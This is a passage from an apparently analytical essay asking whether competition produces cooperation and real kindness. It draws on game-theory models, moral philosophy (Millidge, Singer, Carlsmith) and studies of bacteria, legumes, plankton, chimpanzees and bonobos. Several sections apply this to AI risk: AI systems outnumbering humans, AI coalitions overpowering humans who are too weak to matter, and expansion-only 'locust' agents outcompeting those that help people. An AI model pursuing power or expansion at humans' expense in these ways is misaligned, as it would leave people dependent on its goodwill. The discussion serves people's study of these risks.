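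O'Connor simulated such populations with agents who divided 10 units between them and chose their demands based on what they remembered of earlier encounters. If the two sides' demands added up to more than 10, neither side got anything. When the possible demands were 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger the majority was, the more likely it was to end up with 5.5, and in some simulations this was almost certain. The effect reversed when the lowest demand was only 1 or 2, because accommodating the other side then yielded so little that fast learners did better by demanding more. The reversed effect was weak, since most of those populations settled on an equal split.

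Suspicion of strangers left minorities worse off. With a 90% majority and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7, the majority got 7 in about 20% of simulations. The figure rose to about 85% as O'Connor increased the chance that agents would demand 7 the first time they met someone from the other group. Risk aversion also hurt minorities, because it made a small but certain share more attractive. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that majorities also have the advantage in coercive bargaining when conflict is high.

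Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the idea in the laboratory, where 112 people played a repeated bargaining game in 14 trials. Members of minority groups received less than members of majority groups, and the difference was statistically significant. The experiment was small, but it suggests the effect also occurs outside simulations.

One side can therefore end up with an unfair share even when neither is stronger or more prejudiced. It is unclear whether this effect would favour humans or AI systems. AI systems may adapt faster, which would favour humans, but if they greatly outnumbered humans, then humans would have more practice at giving way, which would favour the AI systems. These models apply only when both parties lose by failing to agree.

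### Stronger than anybody and stronger than everybody

The bullies in Foley and colleagues' simulations are, in Millidge's terms, stronger than anybody else but not necessarily stronger than everybody else combined, because a top-ranked agent wins every fight but never faces a group. Others can contain such an agent by avoiding it, if it needs them. They can also form a coalition, which Foley and colleagues describe as the usual explanation for how groups control a dominant individual. Coalitions require more coordination than avoidance, but they also work against a bully that doesn't need anyone.

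Suppose a bully has a strength of 5.5 and takes 5 units from each of ten others, who each have a strength of 1. Any six of them can stop the bully by fighting together, but each fighter loses 2 units. If exactly six fight, none of them gains by leaving, because a fighter who left would save 2 units but lose 5 to the bully. Hauser and colleagues note that a threshold of this kind can sustain cooperation even in a game played only once. But if nobody else is fighting, a lone fighter would lose 2 units without stopping the bully, so it is also an equilibrium for everyone to submit. The weak need some way to agree on which six will fight.

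The bully can also divide them. If it credibly promises to take nothing from five of the ten, those five have no selfish reason to fight, and the other five are too weak to win. The bully still collects 25 units, down from 50. It would do best to make this offer to those who would be most dangerous in a coalition and take only from the weakest.

If the bully's strength were above 10, even a coalition of everyone else could not stop it. It might still trade on the small scale that Hauser and colleagues' condition allows if the others had something it wanted. But if it could take what it wanted by force, or wanted nothing they could offer, it would have no reason in any of these models to treat them well, and they would have to rely on its values.

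Even a successful coalition does not necessarily protect those outside it. Once the six have defeated the bully, the remaining four are safe from it without having fought. But the six have a combined strength of 6 against the outsiders' 4, so if they stay together, they are stronger than everybody else combined, which the bully never was. Humans too weak to matter in a coalition of AI systems would be in the position of those four.

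## Whether cooperation amounts to goodness

How a stronger neighbour treats someone who can neither help nor harm it depends on what that neighbour cares about. The models of cooperation are of little help here, because they describe what agents do but not why. Millidge's talk did include an account of motives, in which values such as kindness develop from cooperation.

### Values as shortcuts

Millidge begins with the drives that humans seem to share with other mammals. These include affection and anger, which hold groups together, and play and curiosity, which help animals learn by making them explore.

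People learn their values partly from innate drives such as hunger and pain, which reward and punish them directly, but these signals are sparse, and people absorb far more information from the culture around them. Nobody is born knowing that theft is wrong, so a society that relies on honesty has to teach it in a form that children can learn. Each generation refines and rationalises these lessons, which eventually become abstract doctrines such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much welfare they produce. Millidge explains liberalism in a similar way. It lets people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

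On this account, a moral rule is a stored answer to a problem in game theory. Suppose a merchant could steal 10 units from a partner every week, but would be caught one week in five and lose 100 units each time. Stealing every week would lose the merchant an average of 10 units a week, so "never steal" is a good rule. But a merchant who could tell which weeks were safe could steal only in those weeks and gain an average of 8 units a week. The rule is therefore best only for merchants who cannot predict which weeks are safe, or who would have to spend more than 8 units a week to do so.

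Millidge accepts that agents capable enough to calculate when to defect would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense, even if they always concluded that they should not defect and built something we would recognise as a civilisation. This is a large concession, because it means that cooperation can continue without goodness.

### Caring and calculating

One commenter on the transcript thought that Millidge had run together two different distinctions.

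Caring about something for its own sake is different from valuing it as a means to something else. One person might visit a sick friend because they want the friend to feel better, and another because the friend will soon decide who gets a promotion.

The other distinction is between following a habit and working out what to do each time. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years without thinking about it, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. Another person might compare calendars every morning, but both would want a calendar only for what it does.

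Millidge's shortcuts are habits of this kind, and people readily drop habits that stop being useful. The commenter learned as a child to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped almost immediately when it no longer served them well. This takes little intelligence, so values that are only shortcuts would be fragile even among agents who cannot calculate very far ahead. The commenter did not regard anyone who cooperates only out of self-interest as a real friend, whether that person calculates afresh or acts from habit. The first will betray an ally as soon as circumstances change, and the second will do so once the idea occurs to them, a little later.

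The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Suppose again that a player who helps loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, and that the other player will never cooperate again after a defection. A calculating player cooperates if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. If the chance falls to 10%, perhaps because the partner is about to move away, cooperating is worth only about 2.2 points, against 3 for defecting, so the calculating player defects. But suppose a player values each point the partner gains at half a point of their own. This player gives up 1 point by helping and values the partner's gain at 1.5, so they will help even at a last meeting, and even if the partner could never have returned the help. Their concern has limits, since they would not give up 2 points to give the partner 3, but it does not depend on the partner's power.

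The commenter also described caring for its own sake as a product of evolution, and calculated cooperation as something people work out during their lives. The division is not exact, since people sometimes befriend a colleague for convenience and end up caring about them deeply. Calculated cooperation can therefore grow into real concern, as the optimistic argument needs. But these people were already capable of affection, so such cases are not evidence that calculation would produce it in a creature that had none.

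In Millidge's account, competition produces cooperation, which in turn leads people to value friendship for its own sake. Another commenter reversed the last step, arguing that people cooperate because they value friendship. Both can be true on different timescales. Affection may have spread over many generations because it made animals cooperate, while any particular animal cooperates because it feels affection.

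It is less clear why selection would produce affection rather than a talent for calculation. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce suggests that a conscience works as a commitment. People often fail to do what they know is best for them in the long run. Someone who feels that cheating is simply forbidden stops deliberating about it, and so is more likely to keep cooperating. A reputation for firm principles also discourages others from trying to take advantage. However, these benefits depend on human limitations. An agent with perfect self-control would not need a conscience to keep to a plan, and one that could fake a conscience perfectly would get the same reputation without caring about anyone.

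### How kindness reaches those who cannot repay it

Kindness need not be secretly selfish, even if it evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, since the reason a motive evolved is different from the motive itself. *Response to Buller* quotes the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who wrote in 1988 that nobody imagines reproductive success to be a goal that directly governs people's behaviour. Selection explains why parents who comfort a crying baby want the baby to feel better, but the parents need not be thinking about their descendants.

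Joyce adds that selection produces psychological mechanisms, and that what a mechanism does on a given occasion need not help anyone reproduce. The taste for sugar that helped people find ripe fruit now leads them to eat too many biscuits. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise separates the study of how the mind evolved from the study of whether people's present behaviour increases their reproduction. Laland, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, gives one reason evolved mechanisms can fail to aid reproduction today: cities and modern social institutions are very recent in evolutionary terms, so people often live in conditions unlike those that shaped their minds.

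Michael Tomasello's *A Natural History of Human Morality* traces sympathy to parents' care for their offspring, which in some species extends to certain unrelated animals. Ancestral parents had no way to test for shared genes, so selection could have produced a rough rule, such as caring for any child they often saw.

Suppose that helping a child lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the child's by 3, and that four-fifths of the children in an ancestral camp were the helper's full siblings, with the rest unrelated. Average relatedness is then 0.4, so a rule of helping any familiar child gains 0.2 on average (0.4 × 3 − 1) in terms of shared genes, even though a fifth of the help goes to other families. If the helper's descendants live in a city where only a fifth of the familiar children are siblings, the same rule loses 0.7 on average. People still feel sympathy for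 familiar children because genes change much more slowly than cities grow. That sympathy can extend to strangers and to animals that remind people of their own young.

This kindness is real, and it reaches those who can offer nothing in return. But in this example competition favoured it only because most of the help went to relatives, and the help for everyone else was a side effect of a crude rule. If parents could have recognised their relatives perfectly, competition would have favoured a more selective sympathy. Competition does not sustain the wider sympathy in the city either. It survives there only because selection is slow, though it might last a very long time where helping barely reduces the number of children people raise.

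Other drives also act outside the situations they evolved for. Anger and fear that evolved to deal with dangerous rivals can make people attack harmless foreigners. So the crudeness of evolved mechanisms is not by itself a reason to expect their side effects to be kind.

### Whether reason widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives a reason to think that the spread of concern to outsiders was more than an accident. He accepts much of the evolutionary account and, according to Kirkus Reviews, defends genetic explanations of altruism at length. But he argues that although altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, people have developed it into an ethic that they consciously choose.

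Reasoning can extend moral concern beyond one's own group. As Rottschaefer and a co-author explain Singer's argument in the journal *Zygon*, people began to use reason to justify their actions to the rest of their group, and altruistic behaviour became ethical once they based it on principles. "I should have the meat because I want it" will not persuade others who want the meat, so speakers need reasons that others could accept. Singer compares beginning to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because one step leads to the next. Someone who accepts that their own interests do not count for more just because they are theirs can then ask why their tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's, or why human interests should count for more than those of animals.

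But people can reason consistently without extending their moral concern very far. "Everyone should put their own tribe first" applies the same rule to all tribes, and someone can defend it to outsiders without contradiction. Reason may require us to treat similar cases alike, but we still have to decide which similarities matter.

In explaining the views of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carlsmith sets out a more general objection that goes back to David Hume. Intelligence can supply facts and expose inconsistencies, but it can give a person reason to reject one value only by appealing to another value they already have. Learning how much foreigners suffer in a war may lead someone who feels some sympathy for them to conclude that the war is wrong, but a person without that sympathy could use the same facts to plan a better attack.

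Singer might now resist this objection more strongly. In the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer reports being more open to the idea that there are objective moral truths. If we can discover such truths by reasoning, much as we discover mathematical ones, then any sufficiently intelligent being might learn to care about outsiders. Carlsmith points out that we should then expect aliens and AI systems to agree with us about morality once we are all intelligent enough. Even so, they might know what is right and not do it, just as people sometimes accept that they should give money away but keep it anyway.

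Singer also credits reason, writing that it "can master our genes", which suggests that ethical concern can go beyond anything selection favoured, or even against it. Competition may have made our ancestors good at reasoning because reasoning helped them find food and win arguments, with concern for outsiders as a side effect. For this to happen reliably in other reasoning creatures, they would also need some altruism to extend, and would have to value consistency enough to act on it even against their own interests.

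Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a distrust of both nature and intelligence. A deep atheist rejects God and also doubts that nature or reason tends towards the good, which an ordinary atheist may still assume. On most views, only a few of the ways a world could be are good, so without a benevolent creator we have no general reason to expect a natural process to produce a good one. This does not make nature evil, because evolution has no intentions. It produced affectionate parents as well as wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

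Carlsmith notes two limits to this argument. First, it depends on what one values, because someone who cared only about preventing suffering could be content with most arrangements of lifeless matter. Second, evidence about a particular process should soon outweigh a general expectation about all processes, so deep atheists can trust many people, whose values they know something about, without trusting the process that produced them.

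Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, is more hopeful. Nielsen agrees that the universe looks indifferent, but finds it remarkable that small creatures can understand it well enough to make parts of it safe and friendly. In a footnote, Nielsen speculates that brutal competition might naturally produce friendliness, and that aliens might evolve it too. But Nielsen also points out that friendliness is largely absent from many parts of the living world, and that lions seem to divide other animals into friends, prey and those that do not interest them.

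### Moloch and slack

Competition might also destroy values it once produced. Fish evolved eyes under natural selection, and some of their descendants lost them after moving into dark caves. Kindness could disappear in the same way if it stopped being useful.

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" includes a parable about rats that reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats that give up art can then gather more food and raise more young, so art eventually disappears, even though the rats enjoyed it. Alexander concludes that human values can survive in the long run only under a "Gardener", a power that could stop competition from eroding them. He wants humans, or something that respects humans, to fill that role.

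The rats could make art only while they had slack, but Millidge disputes that slack protects values. Without competition to select for what works, creatures change at random, and since most changes are for the worse, they tend to lose fitness without gaining anything we would value. On this view, selection produced affection and the sense of fairness, and slack contributed nothing. The commenter who denied that any natural force systematically produces goodness was replying to this part of the talk, and also denied that competition would be better than slack.

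Millidge's argument about drift is strongest for inherited traits, which change through random mutation when selection no longer maintains them. People with spare time and money, however, choose how to use them based on what they already value, rather than at random. They can teach their children, care for the sick or protect a forest. This slack lets people act on their values even when doing so brings no advantage, but it also lets cruel people be cruel. Competition may have produced many of these values, but it will preserve only those that continue to provide an advantage.

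Millidge recognises this danger in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which describes how AI systems that spend some of their effort helping humans could expand more slowly than systems that spend all of it on expansion. Another commenter on the talk expected human decency to fail for a similar reason. People often cooperate even when it does not benefit them. This works well while they deal only with one another, but it would leave them open to exploitation by flexible, selfish systems that multiply quickly.

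### Races and values that seek only growth

Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* separates two problems that Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish clearly enough. The first arises in races where everyone ends up worse off than they needed to be. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. Civilisations racing to settle the universe might use up enormous resources to go faster, although all would prefer to go more slowly. Coordination can solve such problems, at least in principle, because everyone would gain from an agreement they could trust.

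The harder problem arises when some values have a built-in competitive advantage. Suppose two societies start out equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on art and care for the weak and grows by 9%. After 100 years, the first is about two and a half times as rich as the second, and after 500 years almost 100 times as rich.

The kinder society could respond by copying its rival for now and enjoying its wealth later. Carlsmith discusses this response as the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that good agents have no inherent disadvantage because they can adopt any strategy their rivals use. The standard example of a rival is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Like a good agent, it must gather resources before it can use them, so the good agent can compete in exactly the same way and differ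 only in what it finally does with them. The two could also agree not to waste resources by fighting.

This fails against what Carlsmith calls locust-like values. A "locust" wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would make no sense to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even to make paperclips. A good agent that copied the locust would destroy what it was trying to save. The good agent could not negotiate a slower race either, because the locust values the race itself.

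Good agents may have other disadvantages. They may refuse to lie, steal, or use a winning strategy that causes great suffering. They may have to protect vulnerable people whom their rivals can ignore. They may also take time to reflect, or to make sure their successors will share their values, while less careful competitors move ahead.

But Carlsmith acknowledged that the locust example is slightly unfair, because it lets the critic pick the most troublesome rival imaginable, and actual competition may never produce one. Much also depends on whether resources are easier to defend than to seize. If defence is easier, a good society can grow slowly and still keep what it has. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so thought that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

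If defence is hard, good agents may have to stop locust-like competitors from arising or growing too powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, but finds the prospect frightening. An authority strong enough to prevent dangerous competition everywhere could become a tyranny, or stop people from experimenting and learning. Alexander's Gardener poses the same problem, because it would have no equals to restrain it and would be safe only if it were already good.

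Carlsmith allowed that a world of locusts might have some value. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind capable of that would be conscious. They might also cooperate because it was useful, though Carlsmith doubted that this would make them kind to the weak. Someone in the audience suggested that markets reward goodness because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money people can spend on them.

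## Experiments and field studies on microbes and animals

Bacteria multiply so fast that biologists can run the same contest many times and see which bacteria win. These contests are a good test of whether competition leads to cooperation, but they cannot show whether cooperation leads to goodness, because bacteria presumably have no motives.

### Cheats and cooperators in the laboratory

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in swarms. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body, where a small minority become tough spores that can survive until conditions improve. Many of the others die, and the compounds they release may help their neighbours become spores. A strain that lost a smaller share of its cells than other strains in the same fruiting body could leave more descendants.

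Michigan State University's *Cheating Can Pay When You're a Bacterium* (2000) describes how Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski found cheating strains of bacteria. Some of their bacteria had spent 1,000 generations in liquid culture, where they had no use for fruiting bodies, and had become bad at making them. Three other strains had known mutations in the genes for development. All of them formed spores poorly when starved alone. When starved alongside normal bacteria, some formed spores better, because the normal cells supplied chemical signals that the mutants failed to make. Several formed spores at a higher rate than the normal cells.

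These cheats still need cooperators to exploit. If a cheat always leaves twice as many spores as a cooperator, and a group's total output is proportional to its share of cooperators, cheats that start at 1% of the population reach about 91% after ten rounds of starvation. By then the group makes less than a tenth as many spores as it did at first. Velicer compared the danger to insurance fraud, which would bankrupt the insurers if too many people committed it. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, *Myxococcus* cheats have repeatedly spread at the expense of cooperators in the laboratory, and some of these populations crashed or died out.

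Cooperation fared better in other experiments with the same species. Discover's *Bacteria Find They Can All Get Along* reports that Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu worked with a mutant that could no longer take part in the usual group activities, and its descendants evolved new kinds of social behaviour. Infection Control Today describes a later study in which *Myxococcus* evolved a form of policing that removed the cheats' advantage. Cheats do not always win, but nothing in the process guides a population away from collapse. Unlike bacteria, creatures that reason could foresee the collapse and agree to prevent it.

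According to kin selection theory, cooperation should do best where neighbours are closely related. But relatives living side by side also compete for food, and helping one relative at another's expense does little to spread the genes they share. In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling separated these two effects using *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Its cells release molecules called siderophores, which capture scarce iron in a form that any nearby cell can take up. A mutant that makes no siderophores saves the resources needed to produce them and uses the iron its neighbours have captured.

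The researchers began with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats, divided among a set of tubes. To create high relatedness, they started each tube with a single strain, and to create low relatedness, they put both strains in every tube. They also varied whether competition was global or local. Under global competition, they pooled the tubes and picked colonies at random to found the next round, so tubes that had grown well contributed more colonies. Under local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube.

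If a tube of cooperators grows to 300 million cells and a tube of cheats grows to 100 million, pooling all the cells makes cooperators three-quarters of the next round. If each tube instead contributes the same number of cells, cooperators stay at half, so growing more gives them no advantage.

After six rounds, or about 42 generations, high relatedness and global competition had both favoured cooperators, and relatedness mattered less when competition was local. But cooperators became more common than at the start only in the treatment that combined high relatedness with global competition. Cheats became more common in two of the other three treatments, and neither type clearly gained in the third. Competition can therefore increase cooperation when it is between groups, but it tends to reduce cooperation when it is between neighbours.

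Siderophores help the bacteria grow in an infected person, so an infection in which the bacteria cooperate more is likely to do the patient more harm. The researchers suggested that doctors might one day make infections milder by encouraging competition between neighbouring bacteria.

Cooperation within a strain doesn't necessarily extend to other strains of the same species. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) studied nine natural strains of *Myxococcus* from places far apart. Each strain made spores well by itself. When the researchers starved the strains in pairs, at least one usually seriously harmed the other, and some mixed populations died out.

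### How bacterial species treat one another

To find out how two species affect each other, biologists usually grow them separately and then together. Both may gain (mutualism), both may lose (competition), or one may gain at the other's expense, as a parasite does. One may also gain or lose while the other stays much the same.

In 2012, Kevin Foster and Thomas Bell published a survey of bacteria from tree hollows that collect rainwater. Most pairs of species hindered each other on balance, and both species gained in fewer than 10% of pairs. In 2021, Kehe, Ortiz and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Positive interactions are common among culturable bacteria*. They grew 20 species of soil bacteria in pairs on 40 different carbon sources and made 180,408 measurements, most of which must have been repeats because there were only 7,600 combinations of pair and carbon source. More than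 40% of the interactions included a positive effect.

The two surveys counted different things. Palmer and Foster pointed out in *Bacterial species rarely work together* that Kehe and colleagues counted an interaction as positive if at least one species gained, so a parasite feeding on its host would count. Kehe and colleagues described the positive interactions as mainly parasitism. According to MicroBites' *Positive news on the social life of bacteria* (2021), 22% of the interactions were parasitic and 5% were mutualistic. The other positive interactions, at least 13%, helped one species without much effect on the other.

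The share of positive effects is much lower if we count each direction separately. A hundred interactions contain 200 one-way effects. The 22 parasitic interactions include 22 positive effects, the 5 mutualisms include 10, and the other 13 include 13, which makes 45 out of 200, or about 23%. *Interactions between Culturable Bacteria Are Predicted by Individual Species' Growth* (Nestor, Toledano and Friedman, 2023) analysed what appears to be the same dataset and found that 76% of one-way effects were negative. "More than 40% positive" and "76% negative" can both be accurate, because the first figure counts interactions with at least one positive effect and the second counts one-way effects.

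Much of the help was probably accidental. When one strain could not grow on the available food and its partner grew strongly, the first strain did better with its partner than alone 85% of the time. It could presumably live on substances that its partner released while feeding. Those substances would be a by-product, like the elephant's dung, and not a sign of cooperation.

The number of foods available also affects how bacteria interact. Ono, Tsuru and Furusawa (2025), in *Carbon source diversity shapes bacterial interspecies interactions*, tested 28 pairs of bacteria on 16 single foods and on mixtures of two to 16, keeping the total amount of food the same. Helpful interactions were frequent on single foods, but the bacteria became more competitive as the number of foods rose. Ono and colleagues suggest that more varied mixtures give species more to compete over. This helps to explain why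 Kehe and colleagues, who mainly used one food at a time, found so many helpful interactions, since most of the earlier surveys used natural mixtures of many foods.

Mutual benefit is rare in every one of these surveys:

| Where the bacteria came from | Share of interactions in which both species gained |
|---|---|
| Tree holes | Under 10% |
| Human gut, earlier study | About 6% |
| Soil | 5% |
| Nematode worms | About 2% |
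| Human gut, 2026 study | 0.36% |
| Mouse gut | None of 66 |

Palmer and Foster's review covers all of these except the 2026 study, *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species*, by Buyanbadrakh, Baland and colleagues. They grew each of 36 strains for a day, filtered out the cells, and tested how well other strains grew in the used liquid. The liquid cut growth by more than half in 25.1% of the 1,224 tests and more than doubled it in 4.2%. Only two of the 561 pairs tested in both directions helped each other. About 70% of the tests showed no strong effect, so Umeå University's claim in *New study maps how gut bacteria help and hinder each other's growth* (2026) that most interactions were negative is true only of the strong ones.

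Much of the harm, like the help, was accidental. Bacteria had used up nutrients or made the liquid acidic, and when the researchers added fresh nutrients, which also reduced the acidity, the number of strongly inhibited cases fell from 307 to 38. One species, *Veillonella parvula*, reduced the acidity enough for an acid-sensitive species to grow. The strains were never grown together in these tests, so they could not respond to each other. In *Systematic pairwise co-cultures uncover predominant negative interactions among human gut bacteria*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did grow gut bacteria together and also found mostly negative interactions.

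Laboratory experiments on pairs of bacteria may even understate how much bacteria inhibit each other in nature, where they have more neighbours. In *Competitive interactions between culturable bacteria are highly non-additive*, Baichman-Kass, Song and Friedman measured how other species affected the growth of six species. A single neighbouring species reduced growth in 60.5% of cases, and two together reduced it in 77.1%. Palmer and Foster describe a similar result for bacteria from fruit flies, in which nearly all the positive interactions between pairs became negative once researchers added a more natural number of species.

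The clearest exception in Palmer and Foster's review is a few species of bacteria that live in the toxic fluid used for cutting metal. Several of them help one another, but when researchers added nutrients or more species, their effects on one another became more negative. Cooperation was most visible where there was less rivalry, as in the Siberia that Kropotkin described.

### Legumes and their bacteria

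Stable cooperation between species can also evolve, and the partnership between legumes and rhizobia is one of the best-studied examples. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in small swellings, called nodules, on the roots of plants such as soybeans and clover. They convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with food. Converting nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that took the food without converting nitrogen ought to spread.

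In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what happens to rhizobia that supply their host plant with almost no nitrogen. They made ordinary rhizobia behave this way by surrounding some soybean nodules with a gas in which argon replaced nearly all the nitrogen, so the bacteria had almost none to convert. These bacteria multiplied less than those in nodules with normal air, even when both kinds of nodule were on the same plant. The plant appeared to reduce the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules, a response biologists call a sanction.

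Punishment is hard to explain in human groups because individuals can leave it to others. Sanctions by a soybean plant avoid this free-riding problem because the plant gains directly when it stops supporting a useless nodule. The partnership can also work when the bacteria compete with each other. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* describes experiments with all 36 pairings of nine strains. Strains often reduced each other's numbers inside the nodules, but this had a negligible effect on the plant's growth.

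Legumes and rhizobia are extremely unequal partners, since no single bacterium can noticeably help or harm a plant. Rhizobia still do well because the plant needs the nitrogen they supply. This is encouraging for weak parties in general, but it depends on that need, and legumes form fewer nodules in soil that already has plenty of nitrogen. The bacteria can also become less helpful when plants have another source of nitrogen. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues reported that rhizobia from fields fertilised with nitrogen for 22 years were less beneficial to clover than rhizobia from unfertilised fields.

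### Plankton and the survival of variety

Millidge's plankton example addresses a different fear, that hard competition will leave a single winner. Thousands of plankton species share the top few metres of the ocean, according to the science writer Saima Sidik. Quanta Magazine's *Evolution Saves Species From 'Kill the Winner' Disasters* (2018) recounts that the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, at a meeting in 1960, called the survival of so many species "the paradox of the plankton".

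Frequency-dependent selection is one solution. Suppose that without viruses, species A would grow by 10% a day and species B by 8%. Viruses spread more easily among common hosts, and they reduce each species' daily growth by 5 percentage points multiplied by its share of the population. When A makes up nearly all the plankton, it grows by 5% and B by 8%, so B's share increases. The two grow equally fast when A has 70% of the population, and they can coexist indefinitely at that level. But if B would grow by only 4% without viruses, it grows more slowly than A even when it is rare, and it disappears. In this example, both species survive only if the advantage of being rare is larger than A's lead in growth without viruses.

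Ecologists call this kind of process "killing the winner". In the models that Quanta Magazine describes, predation and competition maintain diversity with the help of evolution. Without evolution, a species reduced to small numbers by its predators can easily die out by chance. If prey keep evolving defences and predators keep evolving ways around them, new varieties can replace those that disappear.

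A 2002 experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues shows how much the outcome of competition can depend on the conditions. Of three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one made a poison, one was vulnerable to it, and one was resistant. The poison-making strain killed the vulnerable one, the resistant strain outgrew the poison-making one, and the vulnerable strain outgrew the resistant one, as in rock, paper, scissors. All three survived on an undisturbed surface, where cells mostly met their neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived in a shaken flask, where every cell competed with every other.

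The evidence from plankton therefore supports a narrower claim than Millidge's. Variety can survive hard competition only if something holds back whichever species is winning. In the shaken flask, where competition was just as hard, one strain took over.

Even where many kinds of competitor survive, none of them need be good or care about the others. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) used mathematical models to work out when cheating bacteria lose their advantage as they become common. Under strong selection, this happens if the population is divided into groups or if populations with more cooperators grow faster. This frequency dependence can stop cheats from eliminating cooperators, but it can just as easily stop cooperators from eliminating cheats. Plankton stay varied partly because viruses and predators kill them in enormous numbers.

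### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Many of the most powerful bacterial toxins target other strains of the same species, according to Palmer and Foster, because those strains need the same food and space. Neighbouring groups of chimpanzees also need the same food and space. Chimpanzees, which along with bonobos are our closest living relatives, have friendships and motives, so their behaviour is relevant to goodness as well as cooperation.

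Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities and found 152 killings that researchers had seen, inferred or suspected. About two-thirds were attacks on other communities. The attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one, so they ran little risk. Human disturbance, which some anthropologists had blamed for the violence, did not explain where the killings happened. The pattern fits the idea that chimpanzees kill their rivals when the risk to themselves is low. A patrol can have this advantage even over a community that is just as strong overall, because it may meet one of its members alone.

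The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed at least 21 of their neighbours over about ten years and then, in 2009, expanded their territory by 22%. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that females at Ngogo had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%, so about 34 infants from the later period survived to that age, compared with about nine from the earlier one. This is a before-and-after comparison of one community, so other changes may have contributed. But a gain that large would create strong selection for males who cooperate in killing.

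These raids are cooperative by any biological definition, because the males share the danger and their group benefits from the land. Competition between groups has probably helped to make chimpanzees good allies, much as Millidge's account of human evolution would suggest, but it has also made them dangerous to outsiders. Their loyalty also depends on who currently belongs to the group. Aaron Sandel and David Watts reported in 2021 that after the Ngogo community split in two, males from one new group killed a male from the other, with whom they had once lived.

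Weaker species fare no better. Ngogo chimpanzees hunt red colobus monkeys in groups, and Jeremiah Lwanga and colleagues found in 2011 that the local colobus population had fallen by almost 90% in about 33 years, mainly because of this hunting. The two species exchanged nothing, so the chimpanzees had only future meals to lose by overhunting, and they did not hunt less to preserve them.

Human behaviour cannot be inferred directly from this record. Unlike chimpanzees, people can negotiate a border, promise to respect it, or argue that a raid would be unjust, which gives them more ways to escape a conflict. They can also plan a war in ways that chimpanzees cannot.

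Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, but they treat neighbouring groups very differently from the way chimpanzees do. At Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed two groups that often met and travelled together. In 2023 they reported that members of different groups groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances, even though they were mostly unrelated. The bonobos who cooperated most within their own group were also the most likely to cooperate with outsiders, and they tended to choose outsiders who were cooperative too. This choosiness suggests reciprocity, so the friendliness is not clear evidence of concern for those who can give nothing back.

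In 2013, Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare tested whether bonobos at a sanctuary would share food with strangers. The bonobos would open a door to let a stranger share their food, apparently because they wanted its company. They would also help a stranger reach food when they could not interact with it and got nothing for themselves, which is more than reciprocity requires. But they would not give up their own food unless they could interact with the stranger.

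Maud Mouginot and colleagues found in 2024 that male bonobos at Kokolopori were aggressive towards other males almost three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. But bonobos do not seem to make a habit of banding together to kill. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities, although researchers had watched bonobos for far fewer years than chimpanzees.

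Primatologists disagree about why the two species differ, and the question is hard to settle with only one pair of species to compare. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has suggested that food is part of the reason. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where there are no gorillas to eat the plants on the forest floor. With more to eat, bonobos can travel in larger and steadier parties, which leaves fewer individuals alone for a gang of males to attack and allows females to form alliances against aggressive males. On this explanation, bonobos became tolerant partly because they had less competition for food.

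## The human record between groups of similar power

Male chimpanzees that raid together can win land for their group, and Charles Darwin thought that fighting between tribes had shaped human morals in a similar way. He wrote that tribes with more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" would defeat other tribes and spread. If he was right, competition produced people who will risk their lives for one another, which would support much of the optimistic claim. The competitors were also roughly equal, since neighbouring bands of foragers were usually small and had similar weapons.

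### A model in which war favours altruists

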